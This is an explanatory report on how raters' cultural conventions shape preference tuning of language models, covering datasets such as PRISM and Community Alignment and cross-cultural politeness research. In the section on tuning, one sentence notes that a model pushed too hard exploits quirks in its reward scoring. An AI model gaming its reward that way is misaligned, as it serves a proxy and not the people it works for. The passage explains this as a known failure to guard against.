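# Whose Rater Norms Should Govern Preference Tuning for Models Used Across Cultures

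## How do raters' conventions get into a language model?

Preference tuning trains a language model to produce answers that people, or another model standing in for them, judge better. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. A pretrained model can write in almost any register, rude or courteous, but has no settled way of answering a question until preference tuning gives it one. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), depends on raters, people paid by a company to compare several answers to the same request and mark which are better.

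Raters bring conventions to this work, such as how bluntly one may criticize a stranger and when a request deserves a refusal. These rater norms vary between people and places, while the finished model may serve users in many countries.

Suppose a user asks for feedback on a plan for a café whose rent would take most of its forecast income. Answer A says bluntly that the plan will fail because the rent is far too high, and that the user should find other premises or drop the idea. Answer B praises the concept at length and suggests, near the end, that the user might enjoy taking another look at costs. Answer C thanks the user for sharing the plan, then explains considerately that the café cannot survive at this rent. A and C have the same substance (what an answer asserts, advises or refuses) but differ in manner (tone, formality and softening). B is as gentle as C, but the user could miss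 its warning and sign the lease. Which of these answers a model learns to give depends on which raters its developer asked and how the developer phrased the question.

### From comparisons to a tuned model

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a tuned version of its GPT-3 model, is old by the field's standards, but its makers described the whole procedure, which later developers mostly have not. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts (the requests a model receives), and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. For a larger set of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked four to nine candidate answers per prompt from best to worst. Each ranking can be split into pairs, so four answers yield six comparisons and nine yield thirty-six.

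No company can have a person score every answer that a model produces during training. The comparisons therefore serve to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for paired comparisons:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

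Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two candidate answers, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to that prompt. P is the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as y₁'s score rises above y₂'s. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 60 raters in 100 pick the heavily softened answer B over C, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(60/40), or about 0.41. No variable in the formula represents the rater.

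In the last step the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the results, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scores higher. Pushed too hard, a model learns to exploit quirks in the scoring, so Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for straying from the model they had started with. In its basic form, the quantity to maximize on average is

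r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y | x) is the same probability before this step began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. They used β = 0.02. This arithmetic is kind to majorities. At the exact optimum, the odds of B against C equal their starting odds multiplied by exp(gap/β), and with a gap of 0.41 that multiplier runs to several hundred million. Real training stops well short of the optimum. Still, a modest majority among raters can turn into a near-uniform habit in the model.

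Developers have since simplified this process. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) extends almost all of his analysis of raters to such methods, since they train on the same human judgements. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced, replaces the human rater with a language model that compares answers against a written list of principles. This is much cheaper, but norms still enter through the designers' choice of principles and through the AI judge, which interprets those principles using the word meanings it learned in pretraining. An AI judge instructed to prefer the more respectful answer must still classify answer A as disrespectful or merely direct.

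### Five points of entry

Norms enter a language model at five points. Debate about rater norms tends to focus on one of them, who the raters are, but a developer could change that without changing the other four.

The prompts, chosen before rating begins, determine which situations raters judge. InstructGPT's prompts came mainly from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a web page. For most of the project, those customers came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees, and about 96 percent of the data was in English. If nobody asks how to decline an invitation from an elder, the raters' comparisons contain no information about how to do so.

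Raters can choose only among the candidate answers they are shown. Suppose the model produces answer A, which is frank but blunt, and answer B, which is gentle but flattering, but never answer C, which is frank and gentle. A rater who wants C must give up either frankness or gentleness, and a label preferring B to A doesn't record whether the rater chose B for its courtesy or its flattery. Including C would help distinguish these motives, because comparing it with A tests manner and comparing it with B tests substance. In InstructGPT, most candidates came from a model that had already learned to imitate the contractors' demonstrations, so the habits it learned at that stage limited what raters could later prefer.

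Instructions to raters carry norms of their own. OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same person could rank the same answers differently at each stage. For borderline cases, the evaluation guidelines told them to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help. The answer depends partly on what the rater expects of good customer service, even though the question sounds neutral.

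Rater selection is the fourth point, and it involves more than nationality. OpenAI tested applicants on how often they agreed with the researchers' labels, with a soft cutoff at 75 percent agreement both for flagging sensitive speech and for comparing answers. Such a test can admit people from many countries while favouring those who already judge as the researchers do.

The last step is to combine the judgements. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, although their contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. The reward model then fitted one set of scores to everyone's choices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) states the assumption behind this common practice, which is that each answer has some fixed probability of being preferred and disagreement is noise around it. Under that assumption, a cultural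 difference looks the same as a misclick, and the fitted scores can hide it.

### Their own view, or a written standard

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of instructing raters that dataset makers had often conflated. In descriptive annotation, developers ask raters for their own views and welcome disagreement, much as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, developers ask raters to apply a standard that someone else has written, and they treat disagreement as a sign that a rater erred or that the standard is unclear.

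They tested the contrast on hate speech. Sixty people, in three groups of twenty, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. Another judged whether it met the criteria in detailed guidelines. A control group answered the second question with only a short definition. The table gives average agreement between pairs of raters and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement.

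| Group | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group was told to apply criteria, but the criteria were thin, so these raters fell back on their own views and disagreed about as much as the raters who had been invited to use their own views. The mechanism plausibly carries over to preference tuning, but the exact figures will not, because raters judged posts rather than chatbot answers and gave yes-or-no labels, which are simpler than rankings. High agreement shows only that the raters followed the guidelines, which could be parochial or bad.

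Both approaches have limits. A descriptive dataset depends on who is sampled, and Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of beliefs about a single item takes dozens if not hundreds of raters. They cite Sap and colleagues, who collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples. A prescriptive dataset puts its norm in written guidelines that outsiders can read and object to, but somebody still has to decide what the guidelines say, and no guideline covers every case.

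The dispute over whose norms should govern depends on this distinction. The case for local raters (people from the community a model will serve, judging in its language) is largely a case for descriptive annotation, because the developer wants to collect their conventions. Under a universal rubric, one set of criteria for users everywhere, the rater's own conventions are a source of error, and a rater in Lagos and a rater in Lyon should ideally give the same label. A developer who hires locally but gives everyone the same detailed rubric gains knowledge of the language but learns rather little about the local norm. Coyne makes a related distinction among the reasons a developer should heed raters. They may be extending the designers' judgement to new cases, supplying evidence about facts or about a community's standards, or exercising authority as representatives of the public. He argues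 that a developer who selects raters for agreement with its own staff cannot also claim that they speak for the public.

Practice has been muddled on this point. Ouyang and colleagues said they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", but they gave contractors broad words such as "helpful" and advised them to use their best judgement. Coyne suspects that some raters in this position guess at company policy, while others give their own opinion or their idea of what most people think. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit. The Community Alignment dataset is descriptive by design. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), its 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India were told to follow their individual opinion and were given no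 external rubric.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people asked for their own view often make up a preference on the spot or answer without holding any opinion, and that this is common for the value judgements that matter most in tuning. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from preference data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. A difference between the labels from two countries' raters therefore may not reflect a difference in norms. Before concluding that it does, one would want to know whether the same people give the same answers twice.

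### Who the raters have been

InstructGPT had about 40 contractors, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Nineteen answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American, or about four, four and three people. Most of the other nationalities had one respondent each. Three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The researchers wrote that the group was clearly not representative of the people who would use the models.

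The InstructGPT researchers checked whether their results depended on the 40 contractors who had produced the training data. A second group, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. This suggests that the results were not peculiar to the original 40, but it is little evidence about culture. The new contractors came from the same vendors, and they were comparing a tuned model with a much worse one. People with quite different ideas of politeness could easily agree on that choice.

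The raters who produced Anthropic's public dataset of roughly 160,000 comparisons from the same year were all based in the United States, and 68 percent were white, according to Chalkidis (2025), whose *Decoding Alignment* surveys the public documents of six model families. Less information is public about later raters. Chalkidis found nothing further on how OpenAI hired or selected raters for GPT-4 and its successors. Anthropic mentioned adding "some non-English human feedback data" for Claude 2, without saying how much or from where. Google wrote that it considers gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" data projects. That list doesn't include nationality or language, and it is unclear whether the projects included preference data.

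The fullest recent check is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), which scored 13 companies on what they disclose. Its criteria include the five largest sources of new human-made data, the instructions given to the workers, and their pay, location and protections. On data acquisition as a whole, which also covers areas such as web crawling and licensing, the companies earned 31 percent of the available points on average. IBM earned all of them, OpenAI 8 percent, and Mistral and xAI none. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the index's scoresheet for the company's o3 model, lists the sources, instructions and location as "Not disclosed". OpenAI's one point in this category was for describing its web crawler. For Claude 4, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes a statement that the training data included material from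 "data-labeling services and paid contractors", which could describe raters in any country.

Even a perfect score would leave much of the question open. To earn the point on location, a company only has to name countries that supply at least a quarter of the workers behind a data source, so a pool spread evenly over five countries could go unlisted. The index has no item for raters' languages or expertise, so a company could earn full marks without revealing whether the person who ranked three Hindi answers about a café grew up speaking Hindi or had read a business plan.

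## Do people in different countries prefer different answers?

Not knowing where raters come from matters more if people in different countries want different answers from a chatbot, because raters in Manila could then teach a model different habits than raters in Ohio. Several public datasets now record who gave each judgement, so outsiders can check. Average judgements do differ between countries, but people from the same country disagree with one another nearly as often as they disagree with foreigners.

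### PRISM

At the end of 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, the first large dataset of this kind. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values. Most then held about six conversations with chatbots, for a total of 8,011: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something people in their community would dispute. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants had no guidelines on what made an answer good, so their ratings are descriptive in Röttger and colleagues' sense.

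The ranking of the models changed with the participants' region. Compared with the overall order, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model from Meta ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. However, rankings exaggerate small gaps between models. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 people from the sample, the results were noisy and barely separated the top ten models. Participants also chose their own topics. Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region, and some models handle controversy better than everyday requests. A model can therefore rise or fall in a region because of what people there talk about, even if their tastes are the same as elsewhere.

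Raters in different countries can rank models differently even when the models are almost equally preferred. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that on marketing tasks, British and Australian raters tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat, while Americans favoured OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower with the other two groups. But the best and worst models were usually less than 0.3 apart on the Bradley-Terry scale. At a gap of 0.3, the worst model would still beat the best in 43% of comparisons.

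Disagreement within a country is easier to see. In PRISM's census-matched American sample, the most popular model was a person's first choice only 45 percent of the time when shown with three others. Participants who asked near-identical questions, such as whether God exists, preferred different answers. Kirk and colleagues also simulated having groups of 100 people choose one model for everyone. Compared with representative groups, all-white groups chose models that suited the American sample as a whole better but its non-white members worse.

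PRISM may well understate national differences. A Mexican crowdworker who takes English-language tasks online probably has more in common with a crowdworker in Leeds than most Mexicans do, and the sample leaned white, Western and educated. The models were also instructed to answer in 50 words or fewer, which left little room for courtesies that might vary between cultures.

### Fifteen thousand people, four answers

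Meta's researchers avoided the English-only problem by running the survey for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (revised February 2026) in five languages. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as how to overcome stage fright or how to toast a groom whom the user once dated, and picked the best of four short answers to each. Professional translators translated the material into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, though half of the Indian respondents read it in English.

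Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote all four answers. One was its ordinary reply. For the other three, the researchers prompted it to express different values, then selected and labelled the results by hand. In 70 percent of the sets, these three answers represented the two ends and the middle of one of two value dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the long-running World Values Survey.

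One dimension runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones (reason, individual choice). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security, wariness of outsiders) to self-expression (tolerance, a say in decisions, care for the environment). If a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", a traditional answer might be that faith brings strength, and a secular one might be that healing takes time.

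The researchers scored each choice 1 if it fell at the secular-rational or self-expression end, 0.5 if it fell in the middle and 0 if it fell at the opposite end, then averaged each person's scores. In all five countries, people's averages spread widely around the middle, with a substantial number of people in every combination of the two dimensions, and the five distributions looked much alike. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions separate countries well when pollsters ask about God, abortion or national pride, but they did not account for differences between countries in these choices. The researchers suspect that everyday requests, such as for travel tips or a blog headline, do not reveal those differences.

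Part of the spread within countries must be noise, though. The main analysis excludes every choice of Llama's ordinary reply, which Americans chose 61 percent of the time. A typical American saw about 14 sets built on the two dimensions, so only five or six choices remain to estimate that person's position on both. People choosing at random would also score near the middle on average, but their individual scores would vary widely.

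The survey's clearest national difference is in the omitted choices. Italians chose the ordinary reply 53 percent of the time, the French 51 percent, Brazilians 45 percent and Indians 35 percent. Random guessing would give 25 percent. Perhaps the reply suits American taste best. Perhaps it reads slightly less well in translation, or some countries' panels had more inattentive respondents, whose guesses lowered the figure.

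The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge where each answer fell. In English, the models' average scores were almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side, and only 41 percent of people had preference scores at least as high on each dimension as the lowest-scoring model. The other 59 percent were more traditional than every model, more survival-minded than every model, or both.

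In the United States, Italy and France, Llama's ordinary reply beat the other three answers combined. The main analysis drops those votes, so it does not show that 59 percent of people dislike what chatbots tell them. It does suggest that when people wanted something other than the default, they often wanted something that no model offered unprompted. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival-minded answers. The models tested, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old.

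### How ordinary sampling hides disagreement

The same lean distorts the datasets models learn from. Developers usually produce candidate answers by running a model several times on one prompt, with some randomness in its choice of words. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, did not reliably widen the range of values in the answers. On average across the models in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, only 15 percent of sets of four candidate answers contained at least one traditional answer, and 30 percent contained a survival-minded one.

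Suppose half of a country's raters would like a grieving user to hear something about faith. At that rate, 85 out of 100 sets of answers would give them no such answer to choose. In those sets, they would vote for whichever secular answer reads best, so they would appear to agree with the raters who wanted a secular answer. Hiring more raters, or raters from more places, would not change this.

The researchers' remedy was to ask the model for four answers at once "that represent diverse values", instead of running it four separate times. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Traditional answers then appeared in 60 percent of sets and survival-minded ones in 53 percent, although the prompt mentioned neither.

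They ran a training experiment on PRISM's opening prompts to test whether this changed what a model could learn. GPT-4o stood in for a rater with one fixed taste, such as always choosing the more traditional answer. The researchers tuned two Llama models on its choices among three kinds of candidates: repeated samples from one model, the original answers from PRISM's 21 models, and answers from one model prompted to make them diverse. With repeated samples or PRISM's original answers, the tuned models satisfied the chosen taste better than their starting versions only about half the time, as chance would predict. With the deliberately diverse answers, they did so about 70 to 90 percent of the time.

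GPT-4o both chose the training answers and graded the results, so the experiment isolates the effect of the candidate answers but doesn't measure how consistently real raters want traditional ones. The new prompt also might not make the answers vary in manner, since four answers to the café owner could differ on family, faith and ambition and all be blunt.

The team used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which is much larger than PRISM and designed differently:

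| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

In the first turn, raters chose among three deliberately diverse answers and one ordinary Llama reply. They judged fixed prompts as well as their own, and continued each conversation for two to four turns. For 44 percent of comparisons, they also explained their choice in writing, which can help distinguish whether they preferred an answer because it was courteous or because it flattered them.

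The shared prompts fix PRISM's worst weakness, because when Italians and Brazilians judge the same answers, a difference between their choices cannot come from a difference in subject. The raters may not represent their countries well, since they came through a data-labelling platform that paid them $28 to $90 an hour. However, 2,215 of them form subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. None of the five countries is in Africa, East Asia or the Middle East.

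### Judging what is offensive or unsafe

Safety researchers more often have many people rate the same text, but they seldom record where those people come from. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reviewed 1,062 records and found eight safety datasets that reported both the demographics and the geographical background of their raters. One is DICES, from 2023, in which 119 people in the United States and India judged the safety of 990 chatbot conversations, with about 52 ratings per conversation.

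*D3CODE* is the largest of the eight by number of ratings. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 English-language social media comments on a scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The pool held 4,554 comments, and at least three people from every region rated each one.

Raters agreed with others from their own region only a little more than with outsiders. On a chance-corrected scale similar to Fleiss' kappa, North Americans scored 0.14 among themselves and 0.11 with everyone else. For sub-Saharan Africans, the scores were 0.14 and 0.10. In what Davani and colleagues call the Sinosphere, a region that includes China, both scores were 0.09.

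Everyone also completed a questionnaire on moral values, which the researchers used to sort people into six groups without regard to nationality. Members of one group agreed with each other more than people in any region did, at 0.18. Agreement in another group was only 0.07, so grouping people by values did not consistently produce more agreement than grouping them by region.

The comments that divided the regions most do not follow an obvious pattern. For example, raters in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found a complaint about transgender athletes offensive on balance, while raters in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Sinosphere and the Indian cultural sphere did not. This split does not match a divide between the West and the rest of the world. It might be due to chance, since each comment had about 32 ratings on average across eight regions, or roughly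 four people per region.

D3CODE also leaves out anyone who is not fluent in English, as PRISM does. Davani and colleagues deliberately drew half of the comments from those likely to divide people and another 40 percent from those that mention groups such as Muslims or gay people, so raters would probably agree more about ordinary text.

### Between countries and within them

How much of this disagreement follows national lines? Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, divide each judgement into three parts:

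y = c(x) + δ(x, z) + ε

Here y is one person's verdict on text x, c(x) is how raters in general see that text, δ(x, z) is the typical shift from that general view among people with profile z, and ε is everything else about the individual. A profile covers traits such as age, gender and country. Wang and colleagues applied this model to D3CODE, DICES and POPQUORN, another collection of offensiveness ratings. No single trait explained more than 6.2 percent of the variation in how people labelled the same text in D3CODE, 2.6 percent in POPQUORN or 1.7 percent in DICES. Overall agreement ranged from 63 to 71 percent, and two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

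A rater's profile is therefore a poor guide to that rater's labels. When Wang and colleagues prompted language models to predict individual labels, accuracy was 58.7 percent without the profile and at most 58.9 percent with it, where guessing scores 50. Predictions of the average label did improve, with mean squared error falling from 0.191 to as little as 0.128. This is because, if individual quirks have variance σ², averaging n raters reduces it to σ²/n but preserves any shift the whole group shares.

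Nationality can explain little of the variation in individual verdicts even when the majorities in two countries disagree. If 45 percent of people find a text offensive in one country and 55 percent do in another of equal size, nationality explains just 1 percent of the variation and is almost useless for guessing one person's view. A thousand raters per country would still clearly show the disagreement between the majorities. A share of 6.2 percent, the top of the range, corresponds to a split of about 38 against 62 between two equal groups. Preference tuning can turn a modest majority preference into near-uniform behaviour, so tuning separately for two such countries could produce models that behave in opposite ways. Each model would suit about 62 percent of people in its own country and 38 percent in the other.

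Saakyan and colleagues measured something narrower, the difference between strict and lenient raters. They grouped countries into cultural zones with similar values and history, then calculated how much of that difference a rater's zone accounts for. The average across the eight datasets was about 5 percent, roughly the same as for age, gender, ethnicity and other demographic traits combined. In six of the eight, adding the zone to those traits still improved the predictions. For D3CODE, the zone accounted for 5.2 percent and demographics for 0.8 percent, but for PRISM the figures were 1.4 and 2.7 percent. The highest figure for zones, 18 percent, comes from CulturalFrames, a set of image ratings. Raters from each culture judged different images, so it is hard to separate differences between the raters from differences between the images.

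Two countries may be equally strict overall but object to different things, so Saakyan and colleagues also analyzed the texts individually. They divided countries into four quadrants along Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions and called an item culturally sensitive if one quadrant would probably judge it unsafe while the others would probably judge it safe. In most of the datasets, about 10 percent of items met this test. One was an angry comment about the Catholic Church. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries judged it harmful, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

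"Probably" meant a joint probability above 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, the share of culturally sensitive items fell to about 3 percent. A quadrant could qualify with only three raters, so some of the 10 percent is likely due to chance. Even 3 percent matters to a developer who screens millions of answers, because a pool of raters without the objecting quadrant would pass all of those items as safe.

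Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, found no demographic trait with a clear effect of its own in POPQUORN or in MHS, a hate speech dataset. Earlier researchers had reported such effects in POPQUORN. The results probably differ because Maurer and colleagues accounted for how strict each rater was. Without that adjustment, a few unusually strict people can make their whole group look strict. Neither dataset lists raters' nationality, so this result is more a warning about method than evidence about countries.

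Combinations of traits explain raters' judgments better than single traits do. In *PluriHarms* (2026), raters' traits explained 2.3 percent of the variation in harm ratings when taken one by one, and 6.9 percent when the analysis also allowed them to interact. Neither figure could have been very high, since most of the variation lay between prompts. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) also reports that rich combinations of traits contribute substantially. By contrast, Orlikowski and colleagues found in 2023 that grouping raters by one trait at a time predicted their labels no better than grouping them at random. A developer who recruits by nationality alone may therefore miss much of the variation that raters' backgrounds can explain.

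### What people say they want

Even a reliable difference in ratings would not show that people want a chatbot to follow local norms. PRISM's opening survey came close to measuring this by having participants rate their agreement, from 0 to 100, that various qualities were important in a language model. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. Alignment with values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so many people cared about it and many did not. The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers in 2023, and respondents elsewhere might care more.

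In *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, Google researchers van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) asked 5,629 people in 13 countries whether any aspects of their own culture should never appear in generative AI tools. The share who said yes was 28 percent in Brazil, 29 in France, 33 in Germany, 35 in Indonesia and Japan, 39 in India and 41 in Italy. No answer, whether "yes", "no" or "not sure", won a majority in any of these countries. People who said yes named religion and tradition in every country surveyed, and Germans, South Koreans and Americans often added painful episodes of national history.

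The question is about what AI may depict, including in images, so the answers provide little evidence about how bluntly it should speak or when it should refuse. The samples are also uneven. In the researchers' breakdown, every Nigerian respondent was under 35.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) examined manner more directly, testing more humanlike chatbots on 1,100 people in ten countries and nine languages. The effects on engagement and trust differed around the world. Most countries contributed only 100 people, so the study could detect only large differences between individual countries.

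People can also know a norm without wanting to follow it. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), human participants often recognized their own country's norm but made a different personal choice, such as declining coffee to avoid caffeine late in the day. They often deferred to the norms of distant countries. Language models followed some norms, including those on privacy and gifts, more strictly than people did. A model or a foreign rater trying to respect a culture may therefore enforce its norms more strictly than the people who grew up with them.

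## How do norms of politeness, directness and refusal differ across cultures?

A preference label records which answer a rater liked better, but not the social convention behind the choice. Linguists have studied such conventions for half a century, mostly in conversations between people, and still disagree about whether politeness works the same way in every culture.

### Politeness as the protection of face

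The most influential theory of politeness comes from *Universals in language usage* (Brown and Levinson, 1978), which compares English with Tamil, from southern India, and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. The theory starts from face, the public self-image that everyone wants to maintain. Positive face is the wish for approval, and negative face is the wish to act without imposition. Many ordinary acts threaten one or the other. Telling the café owner that the plan will fail threatens positive face, and asking someone for a loan threatens negative face. A refusal threatens both, because it rejects what the other person hoped for and blocks what they meant to do.

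Speakers judge how serious the threat is and phrase the act accordingly:

W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the act, D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition their culture considers that kind of act. As W rises, speakers move from saying the thing bluntly to softening it with friendliness (positive politeness) or with hedges and apologies (negative politeness), then to hinting, and finally to saying nothing. An old friend might tell the café owner that the rent is absurd, while a junior employee might only ask whether the landlord ever negotiates.

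The theory allows for cultural differences, since D, P and R can take different values in different places. Brown and Levinson claim only that the two wants and the way of weighing them are universal. Their formula is hard to apply to a chatbot, though, because a chatbot has no settled rank or social distance relative to its user. A rater who thinks of it as a shop assistant will probably expect more deference than one who thinks of it as a doctor. OpenAI partly settled this question, perhaps unintentionally, when it told InstructGPT's raters to imagine a customer assistant.

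### The objection from Japanese

Matsumoto (1988), in *Reexamination of the universality of face*, argued that Japanese speakers care more about their position in a group and acceptance by it than about guarding private territory. Her best-known example is the sentence "Today is Saturday". In Japanese it can end in *da*, *desu* or *degozaimasu*, from least to most formal, depending on who is listening. The sentence threatens nobody's face, so a theory in which politeness repairs such threats does not obviously explain the choice of ending.

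In a related argument from 1989, the linguist Sachiko Ide distinguished volition, where speakers choose a strategy so that their message will be well received, from discernment (*wakimae*), where they use the form that rank, role and setting require. Ide and her colleagues held that discernment matters more in Japanese and volition more in American English. On this view, Brown and Levinson described volition thoroughly but left out much of what makes Japanese polite.

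Brown and Levinson's defenders replied that the formula can handle honorifics, the word forms that mark respect, because a more powerful listener raises P, which calls for more politeness. Pizziconi, in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, broadly supports Brown and Levinson but finds this reply incomplete because it doesn't explain why a remark about Saturday is a threat to face at all. She also thinks Matsumoto went too far in calling negative face "alien to Japanese". Japanese speakers hedge, apologize and phrase warnings as requests, much as English speakers do when they want to avoid intruding.

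Matsumoto and Pizziconi also disagree about *yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, a greeting that literally means roughly "please treat me favourably". Matsumoto considered it a polite imposition, which Brown and Levinson's theory has trouble explaining. Pizziconi answers that the greeting's humble verb form normally describes acts that benefit the listener. A student can use this form when offering to write down classmates' email addresses for a teacher, but it sounds odd in an offer to write the teacher an essay. She therefore reads the greeting as a compliment to someone important enough to grant favours, which would make it positive politeness.

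Haugh (2005), in *The importance of "place" in Japanese politeness*, agrees with Matsumoto on the main point. He proposes that Japanese politeness rests on "place", meaning both the group someone belongs to and their standing relative to others. For example, when an outsider telephones a company, a secretary uses humble forms even about the boss, because relative to the caller the boss belongs to the secretary's group. Haugh adds that people's use of honorifics varies too much for fixed social rules to determine it directly.

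If Matsumoto and Ide are even partly right, a rubric that defines politeness as softening bad news and leaving users free to choose favors some cultures' norms over others. A rater in Osaka could apply it faithfully and still approve an answer whose verb endings have the wrong level of politeness.

Researchers have nevertheless applied Brown and Levinson's categories to language models. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, used them to write 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, ranging from courteous to rude, and found that polite prompts improved the average quality of answers by up to 11 percent. Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, varied how simulated users spoke to a cooking assistant. Both experiments concern how a user's politeness affects a model's answers, so they provide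 little evidence about which answers users in India or Spain consider polite, the question that matters for rater norms.

### Languages that force a choice

A chatbot can stay vague about its relationship with the user in English but not in Korean, where sentence endings mark that relationship. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) lists six styles of address, two of which are becoming less common. *LoCar* (2026), which evaluates in-car assistants, covers the three most prevalent. The formal *hapsyo* style suits strangers and people who deserve particular respect, *haeyo* is the usual style in everyday conversation, and *hae* is for family and close friends.

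A Korean rater instructed to prefer the warmer answer can't tell from that instruction which verb ending to reward. *Hae* is warm between friends, but it could sound insolent from the voice assistant in a driver's new car. Somebody has to decide the assistant's social position, and a rubric translated from English may not address it.

Extra politeness can also be a mistake. Bangla has three words for "you": the formal *apni*, the familiar *tumi* and the intimate *tui*. In *BanglaSocialBench* (2026), a test based on social situations in Bangladesh, most models were too formal much more often than they were too familiar. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemma 3 12B frequently used *apni* where Bangladeshis would prefer *tumi* or *tui*. This may matter little when a stranger asks about train times, but it could make a user sound cold when the model drafts a message to their best friend. *BanglaSocialBench*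 suggests that the cause may be training text, since most readily available Bangla is formal. If so, the models picked up the habit before any rater saw an answer, and raters would have to correct it.

### Taarof

The Persian custom of taarof shows how an answer can be courteous and still wrong. In taarof, people make ritual offers, refusals and compliments that they often don't mean literally. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time." The passenger is expected to insist on paying, though in many countries it would be polite to accept with warm thanks.

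*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) turns academic and cultural descriptions of taarof into a benchmark of 450 role-play scenarios. Each scenario specifies a setting, two roles, some context and an opening remark, along with an expected behaviour that the tested model does not see. Taarof is expected in about 70 percent of the scenarios and would be out of place in the rest. In one of the latter, an employee offers the chief executive a traditional tea from the employee's own culture, and declining could seem disrespectful. GPT-4 generated two variations on each original scenario, and five native speakers reviewed the whole set.

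GPT-4 also graded the answers against the expected behaviour. Its verdicts matched human ones in 94 percent of a sample of 50. For comparison, 33 people answered 30 of the scenarios. Eleven were native Persian speakers, eleven were heritage speakers (people with a family connection to the language) and eleven were not Iranian.

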